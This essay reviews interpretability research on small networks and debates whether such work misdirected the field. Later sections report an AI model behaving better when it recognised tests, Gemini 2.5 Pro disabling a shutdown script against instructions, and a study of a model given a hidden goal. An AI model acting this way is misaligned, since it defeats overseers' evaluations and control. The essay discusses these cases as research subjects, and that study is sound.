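Scoring a method against a known circuit assumes that any other explanation is wrong. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's usual criteria single out one explanation. They used networks that compute logic gates and are small enough for a computer to enumerate the candidate explanations.

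The XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two hidden neurons are enough to compute it:

```
n₁ = ReLU(a + b)
n₂ = ReLU(a + b − 0.5)
output = 3n₁ − 4n₂
```

| Inputs *a*, *b* | *n*₁ | *n*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

To describe the neurons as logic gates, a researcher has to decide how active each must be to count as "on", and different choices can give different descriptions that fit every row of the table. If *n*₁ is on from 1 upwards and *n*₂ only at 1.5, then *n*₁ computes OR, *n*₂ computes AND, and the output is "*n*₁ and not *n*₂". If *n*₁ is on only at 2 and *n*₂ from 0.5 upwards, then *n*₁ computes AND, *n*₂ computes OR, and the output is "*n*₂ and not *n*₁".

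Patching can decide between the two descriptions here. If we run the network on (0, 0) but take *n*₁ from the run on (0, 1), the output rises from 0 to 3. The first description predicts a rise, because OR has switched on. The second wrongly predicts no change, because AND is off in both runs.

The networks that Méloux and colleagues trained were harder to interpret because many different explanations fit the same network. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers ran its possible subnetworks separately and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each had an average of 536 consistent descriptions in terms of logic gates, for a total of about 45,500. The researchers then took two different algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that respond to patches exactly as each algorithm predicts. They found 159 matches, with at least one for each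 algorithm, so patching did not determine which algorithm the network used.

Many of these explanations differ very little. Two subnetworks count as different even if one just includes an extra, unneeded neuron, and the same algorithm in two places counts twice. But the two algorithms take different steps, so perfect scores for both are a real conflict.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models have to do far more with each neuron, so they might be less ambiguous than these networks. However, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. Makou and colleagues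 also found many circuits for one task in Pythia, though these were largely interchangeable.

Whether it matters that a network has several possible explanations depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues accept that any one of them may be good enough if researchers can use it to predict and control the network's behaviour. A safety auditor who wants to rule out a hidden second mechanism needs more than prediction and control.

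### AlgZoo and full understanding

*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, released in January as a challenge. The networks perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters but failed to understand it fully.

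ARC defines full understanding as deducing a network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples, while limiting the total surprise, measured in bits. A yes-or-no check that could equally have gone the other way adds one bit, and anything the explanation leaves unexplained adds more. The total should be no larger than the number of bits of optimisation, which is roughly how far training had to narrow down the possible weights.

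The smallest network that Hilton works through has 10 parameters. It reads two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and has to point to the smaller one. ARC wrote a version by hand that is always right:

```
after the first number:    p  = ReLU(x₁)             q  = ReLU(−x₁)
after the second number:   p′ = ReLU(x₂ − p + q)     q′ = ReLU(−x₂ + p − q)
scores:                    first = p′ − q′           second = q′ − p′
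```

For 3 and −1, *p* is 3 and *q* is 0, so *p*′ is 0 and *q*′ is 4. The scores are −4 and 4, and the network correctly picks the second number. It always works because *p* − *q* equals *x*₁, so the first score is *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is positive exactly when the first number is smaller.

The trained network follows the same pattern with less tidy weights, and is wrong about once in 13,000 pairs. To deduce this figure, ARC treats the two numbers as coordinates on a plane. The ReLUs divide the plane into six wedges, and in each wedge the gap between the two scores is a weighted difference of the two numbers. The tally in ARC's *AlgZoo* is:

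- 14 bits for checking the signs of all the weights and the sizes of four of them
- 4 bits for checking which number counts for more in four of the wedges
- about 22 bits for the other two wedges, where the network is accurate only because the two numbers count equally to within about one part in 2,000

This comes to about 40 bits, which ARC thinks plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network. Writing out the ten weights at full precision would take 320 bits.

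The number of wedges grows exponentially with the length of the list, so checking every one soon becomes impractical. The 432-parameter network identifies the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 neurons do. For example, one tracks the largest number so far, and another does the same but leaves out one recent number. Most of the other 11 are densely connected, and the errors in the approximations add up. A reader who took up the challenge found a formula that explained 99% of the variation in the activations of four neurons, but could only partly derive it from the weights.

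Running this network on 10,000 random lists would give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if someone matched random sampling by deduction, using the same amount of computation.

The modulo-113 network has about 500 times as many parameters as ARC's network for finding the second-largest number, yet its main computation fits in four lines. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand. Modular addition may have a neater solution than finding the second-largest number. ARC's standard for an explanation is also much stricter, and explaining 95% of the variation in a network's logits would not meet it.

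### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can also train networks that are easier to interpret, rather than improve the methods. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so the model is less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

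For each of 20 simple tasks, researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task while the rest of the network was held at its average activations. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same loss.

In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The complete circuit has nine connections.

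Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly. It did fail, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unexpected error is better evidence for a circuit than a high score on the examples used to find it.

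Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues could not keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, fewer than GPT-2 small has. They do not expect such models ever to match frontier models. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the need to train special models a downside he accepts because the circuits are so clean.

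One way around this is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In an early test, researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in an ordinary four-layer model. The ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type of mark.

Later work disagrees about how far to trust the sparse models. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, replicated the main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not match what the whole model computes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) is more encouraging, reporting that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models such as the smallest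 Pythia.

The company Guide Labs makes a smaller part of the model readable, at a much lower cost. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B. Just before the output, an extra module splits each prediction into contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. The names come from a library of over 33,000 concepts, which the company used to label more than a trillion tokens of text. A user can strengthen or weaken a concept and see how the output changes.

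The module accounts for 4% of the parameters. In training runs spanning a thousandfold range of computation, it made the models slightly worse. This loss did not grow with scale, and the company's measures of interpretability improved. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

These are the company's own results, and Kimi K3 is 350 times larger. The module also shows which concepts favoured a word, but not how the transformer before it computed those concepts. Madsen and colleagues therefore show that a network's last step can be made readable without much sacrifice, which is a much weaker claim than saying the same of the whole network.

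### From a tiny test to a large model

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot find the circuits in InterpBench will not give faithful results in the most capable language models. This is reasonable for a method that is claimed to work on any transformer, but a method can also fail because the test does not suit it. Gupta and colleagues therefore left out SAEs, because a model that does only one task has too few features for an SAE to separate.

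A failure on a toy model can also expose a specific weakness in a method. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested the kind of transcoder behind the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku on a small logical task with a known mechanism. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same output. The equivalent in Haiku would be a graph that goes from Dallas to Austin without Texas in between. Lindsey and colleagues did find the Texas step, and confirmed it by swapping in California. The toy result does not undermine that experiment, but it is a good reason not to trust a graph that nobody has checked in this way.

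AlgZoo similarly supports only a limited conclusion. If researchers cannot fully explain a 432-parameter network, nobody should believe a claim to have fully explained a language model. ARC goes further and calls understanding these networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, because language models can easily do the same tasks. However, a language model might do them in a way that is easier to follow, and many practical uses of interpretability, such as detecting one kind of bad behaviour, don't require a full explanation.

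Success on a tiny network is weaker evidence. ACDC was among the best methods on InterpBench, but on Pythia it returned quite different circuits from one run to the next. InterpBench was unlikely to reveal this problem because its strict training penalises the alternative routes that make circuits ambiguous. Gupta and colleagues suggest training future test models to implement many circuits at once. Deliberately adding backups, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small, would create alternative routes, which are the most important difficulty to test ACDC on.

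## Did cheap entry draw effort to the wrong systems?

Critics of small-model interpretability suspect that researchers chose systems because they were easy to study, and that the same hours would have produced more on larger models. The charge has three premises:

- Small models are unrepresentative, so most of what researchers learn from them does not carry over.
- Low cost led researchers to choose small models.
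- The same people could have done better work on something else.

Cheap entry drew effort to the wrong systems only if small models are unrepresentative, researchers had something better to work on, and they chose small models because of cost. If a newcomer in 2022 had nothing better to work on, the effort was not misallocated, even if small models are unrepresentative. And if researchers chose small models for some reason other than cost, cheaper access to large ones would have changed little.

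### The critics of 2023

Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, made the case in the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, a series of forum posts that Filan (2023) discussed with him on the podcast AXRP. Casper judged interpretability tools by whether they help people find and fix faults in real systems.

Casper objected to toy tasks because a person could program the solution by hand, which makes it easy to guess what the network is doing. Developers use neural networks for problems that nobody can program by hand, and he expected dangerous failures in advanced systems to have similarly complicated causes. He also complained that papers rarely explained why they had chosen a task, so readers could not rule out that the researchers had tried several and reported the one that worked.

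Later results weaken the point about easy guesses, because they show that a network trained on a simple task can still be hard to explain. A program that finds the second-largest number in a list is easy to write, but ARC could not fully explain a 432-parameter network that does this. Rotation was not the obvious guess for how networks do modular addition, and researchers still disagree about how networks combine permutations.

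The point about selection is harder to answer. Someone who picks tasks where networks turn out to be readable will overestimate how readable networks are in general. Casper tried to avoid this by challenging others to recover the rules he had used to label the training data for an image classifier and a one-layer transformer. He admitted that these were still toy problems, but the people solving them had not chosen them.

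Casper also thought the field relied too much on experts working by hand, and said that the safety community should prioritise only mechanistic work that automates the search for explanations. Researchers have since automated parts of this search. ACDC looks for circuits in GPT-2 small and, more recently, AI agents have been used to describe neurons. Automated circuit searches can return different circuits each time, so the problem is not solved, but small models have been convenient for working on it.

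His broadest complaint was that mechanistic work had not produced tools that engineers wanted to use. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes this for interpretability as a whole. It cites, among other examples, the discovery of induction heads, which led to better state space models, a family of alternatives to the transformer. Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, also credits induction heads with better architectures, but counts this as a harm because it makes AI more capable. Researchers first found these heads in two-layer models, so at least one small-model finding has had a practical use.

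Casper wanted less toy work, saying that exploratory work should continue but should not take up most of the field's effort. He praised Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition for leaving little room for doubt. He was more critical in a forum comment under the name scasper, where he blamed the community's misunderstanding of its own task for "a lot of unproductive work on toy problems".

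Segerie instead thought that interpreting GPT-like models would, for the most part, do little to reduce the risks from AI. He explicitly set aside the interpretability of small models. He remarked that researchers had studied induction heads because they were easy to study, but moving those researchers to a larger model would not have satisfied him. He wanted more people to work on technical questions in AI governance, tests for dangerous capabilities, adversarial attacks and public outreach.

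Segerie called interpretability a "honeypot" for junior researchers. He wrote that it attracts technical people very effectively, but that most of them should then move to other work. He also noted that the interpretability places in the MATS programme were among the most competitive and that some rejected applicants lost their motivation, an effect that lists of successful newcomers leave out. But Segerie said he would not argue much for his alternatives in that post, so his claim that they were better uses of time is mostly an assertion.

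### Nanda's list of fads

By September 2025, Nanda had become a critic of some of the work he had encouraged. His revised guide for newcomers warned them about fads, by which he meant lines of research that are popular for a year or so, make some progress and run into limits. The field then moves on, but newcomers who are catching up on old papers may not notice. He listed three:

- **Toy algorithmic tasks**, including his own work on grokking. Researchers already know that networks trained on such tasks are sometimes interpretable, and Nanda doubted that more specific findings would hold in real models.
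- **Simple circuit finding**, as in the two-name task in GPT-2 small. He still thought the techniques worth learning. But once researchers had found the important heads, they often had no obvious next step, because a single head could do several things. He now wanted a new circuit to reveal something deeper about the model.
- **Incremental work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs)**, such as small changes to their design, or applying them to a task just to see what happens. He made an exception for using SAEs to explore behaviour that nobody yet understands.

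This judgment applies to further projects and does not imply that the first ones were a mistake. Nanda thought it was "pretty cool" that anyone could find such circuits at all. Explaining one arithmetic network may have been an excellent use of a few months in 2022, even though explaining a tenth would be a poor one in 2025.

The third fad is also hard to blame on cheap models, since researchers can evidently misdirect their effort on expensive ones too. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, spent much of 2024 on SAEs, with far more computing power than any newcomer had. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team says that in the six months after Bricken and colleagues' paper, it learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. It blames its choice of measure, because it kept improving how accurately SAEs rebuilt activations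 without knowing how much accuracy anyone needed.

### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, announced that the team behind it had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. The team now starts from a goal that matters for making advanced AI safe, then looks for a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress toward that goal. It tries the simplest methods first, including ones that do not look inside the model.

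Their main example is a problem Anthropic had while testing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on prompts about being tested with those on prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs worked no better than this simple subtraction.

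Nanda said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post appeared, that the field's long pursuit of near-complete understanding had been useless here. He also said that nobody could have studied this behaviour properly a year earlier, because models were not capable enough.

The post recommends starting in settings that resemble future systems in important ways. It excludes toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 small, and models with deliberately planted behaviours. The team considers these so artificial that a researcher could easily study quirks that do not generalise. It accepts that great projects are possible with such models but wants a more convincing reason for each one.

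The team does not apply this rule very strictly. Nanda had recommended models with planted behaviours to newcomers three months before the post, and the post itself praises a study in which Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and had other researchers look for it. In case future AI turns out to be very different from today's language models, the post also suggests studying topics that have stayed relevant for years and across architectures. Its example is superposition, which researchers worked out largely on toy models.

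Practising on an unrepresentative model can also teach a useful method. In Nanda's happier-text exercise on GPT-2 small, newcomers learn the same subtraction technique that Anthropic's researchers used to repair their test. The exercise reveals little about Claude, but someone who has done it would understand the repair.

One commenter on the post objected to the pragmatic position, arguing that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful. The commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to explain the practical value of a theory they had not yet invented. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. But it expects curiosity-driven work to be over-represented already, because researchers enjoy it.

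*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to how the pragmatic approach scores research. The approach compares interpretability methods with methods that treat the model as a black box and so avoid the extra work interpretability takes. Research then survives because it beat the alternative on some measure, whether or not anyone understands the model better. DeepMind's post partly concedes this danger with the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions. Such a detector would do very well on a badly designed test but miss strategic deception.

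### The case for staying small

Leo Gao, who works on weight-sparse transformers at OpenAI, replied with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which gives his personal views. He compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives an incomplete and sometimes misleading picture. Understanding the mechanism is more like using a proper debugger. He also expects the most advanced future systems to look very different from current models. A safety method that works for reasons nobody understands might stop working without warning. Someone who knows why it works has a better chance of noticing which changes would break it.

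Gao thinks small models are a necessary step. His sparse networks cannot scale to frontier models, but he argues that studying a fully interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2. They might find recurring patterns and use them to make their methods more efficient.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The 2022 circuit for the two-name task in GPT-2 small contains 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and leaves the MLP layers unexplained. The newer circuits need about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because his team trained its models to have simple circuits, whereas GPT-2 small was an existing model. The gain is real for his team's models, but it does not yet show that GPT-2 small has become easier to explain.

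Gao also says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation, which he takes to mean that the field has plenty of room for measurable progress. One commenter thought full understanding was unattainable because an AI system absorbs more detail about the world than any person could hold. Even answering one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. The backup heads in GPT-2 small show how hard that is in practice.

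This objection seems right for large models but weaker for tiny ones, which contain much less detail. ARC wants more work on tiny models. It argues that researchers with ambitious goals have "historically underinvested" in fully understanding slightly complex models and put too much into partly understanding extremely complex ones. It suspects that one reason is confusion about what counts as a full explanation. On this view, the field left tiny networks too early, which is nearly the opposite of what Casper thought.

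ARC's and Casper's complaints can both be fair because they apply to different projects. Many small-model papers partially explain an unrepresentative network, which gives engineers little to use and doesn't meet ARC's standard either. A complete explanation of a tiny network would satisfy ARC, while Casper would be satisfied by a project that fixed a fault in a deployed model, even if its explanation was rough.

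Another defence of small systems is that researchers learn from them what understanding a network involves. When researchers know the right answer, they can see how convincing a wrong explanation looks. Méloux and colleagues did this well with XOR networks, showing how many explanations could pass the usual tests. Defenders of toy systems also cite Mendel, who worked out rules of heredity on peas. That analogy supports using small networks to develop standards of evidence more than it supports assuming that their mechanisms are general. Peas were useful to the rest of biology because other organisms inherit traits in much the same way, and critics question whether large networks work like small ones.

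### Did low cost decide which models people studied?

The most direct evidence would be a yearly count of the models that interpretability papers study. We know of no such count, though one may exist. Without it, we can't tell whether GPT-2 small accounted for a tenth of the papers in 2023 or half of them, or how quickly larger models replaced it.

Segerie reports that 14 of the 16 projects at the end of the ARENA course in June 2023 were on interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons also drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. These figures show that interpretability was popular with newcomers compared with other safety topics, but not which models they used. The 14 projects could have been on anything from a toy model to a language model with billions of parameters.

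Even a good count would not show why people chose those models, but the choices of researchers who could afford larger ones offer some evidence. Anthropic's researchers had access to the company's language models when they wrote the papers on two-layer transformers and toy models of superposition. Olah (2023) explained in *Interpretability Dreams* that his team was concentrating on foundations, especially superposition, and had left scaling for later. The team has since scaled its SAEs from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao works at OpenAI and still prefers small networks. These researchers chose small models because they hoped to understand them, and low cost was at most a convenience.

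Taste and prestige probably also played a part. In its post, DeepMind's team admits that interpretability researchers, themselves included, are biased towards elaborate techniques they find intellectually satisfying. One commenter, a long-standing sceptic of the field, blamed researchers' excessive admiration for Olah.

Cost must have mattered more to newcomers with only a free graphics card. But they also read papers by well-funded researchers who had chosen small models for other reasons, so it is hard to separate the influence of cost from that of the papers. It would help to record each group's computing resources alongside the models it studied. If groups with plenty of hardware chose small models about as often as groups with none, cost was probably not the main reason.

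### Could the same people have done better work?

The answer depends heavily on the year. Nanda says interpretability researchers used to have only dull problems, such as modular addition, to practise on, whereas current models show behaviour that seems relevant to safety. A newcomer who decided against studying grokking in 2022 could not have studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being tested, because that model did not exist yet. They could have studied a simple task in a larger open model, but a larger model does not guarantee a better result. DeepMind's study of Chinchilla, for example, was only partly successful.

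By 2025 there were cheap projects on frontier models. DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been told that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem before finishing them all.

The researchers began by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They did not need to examine its activations.

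An outsider could attempt a similar study without a graphics card, using paid access to a model that shows its reasoning. The criticism that effort is going to the wrong systems is therefore much stronger for a GPT-2 small project started today than for one from 2022. But written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to what a model computes, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its own addition showed. In the Gemini study, changing the prompt provided a separate check. If a model's written reasoning concealed how it reached its answer, a researcher might need to examine its activations, which takes skills that people currently practise on small models.

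### The comparison nobody has made

To settle the argument, someone would have to estimate:

```
net value = value of the people trained
          + number of results × chance of carrying over × value of each
          − what the same hours would have yielded elsewhere
```

Small models can be unrepresentative and still be the better use of a newcomer's time, because they allow more projects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 1,000 hours a newcomer could finish either five small-model projects, each with a 20% chance of carrying over, or one large-model project with an 80% chance. If all the results are equally valuable, the small projects yield one useful result on average and the large one yields 0.8. If the small projects' chance is only 10%, they yield 0.5 and are the worse choice unless the extra training they provide is worth at least 0.3 of a result.

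Researchers have measured very little of this. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. That growth is only a rough upper limit on how many people small models could have brought in, because many may have entered another way or would have come regardless. DeepMind's team thinks the skills and tools researchers developed in traditional interpretability transfer well to its new work, which is encouraging, though the team is judging its own experience.

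| Term | Best available evidence | Measured? |
|---|---|---|
| People trained | Wiblin's "hundreds" in the whole field | size of the field only, roughly |
| Value of their training | DeepMind's account of its own researchers | no |
| Number of results | published papers and posts | partly, because most failed projects go unreported |
| Chance of carrying over | tests of particular findings, such as induction heads | for selected cases, with no overall rate |
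| Value of each result | examples of practical use | no |
| Yield of the same hours elsewhere | comparisons of methods on a few tasks | no |

The last row is the hardest to fill in, and the critics disagree about what "elsewhere" means. Some mean a larger model, while Segerie mostly means work outside interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six research orientations, so the field has other options too. It also lists opportunity costs among the risks of mechanistic interpretability.

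The study by Marks and colleagues suggests a fairer comparison. Teams with different tools competed to find the model's hidden goal. According to Nanda, teams using interpretability came first and third, and a team limited to black-box methods came second. A contest with so few teams cannot show which approach is better, but it does test them on the same problem. It also compares the methods, not the models on which people learned them.

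A training programme could test this criticism more directly. After teaching everyone the basics, it could randomly assign half its participants to start on small models and the other half on large open ones, with the same mentors and number of hours. A year later, both groups would investigate an unfamiliar model, and judges who did not know which group each person had been in would rate the work. The programme would also have to record abandoned projects and check whether each group's findings held in other models. One year's intake would probably be too small to detect anything but a large difference, so several programmes would need to take part.
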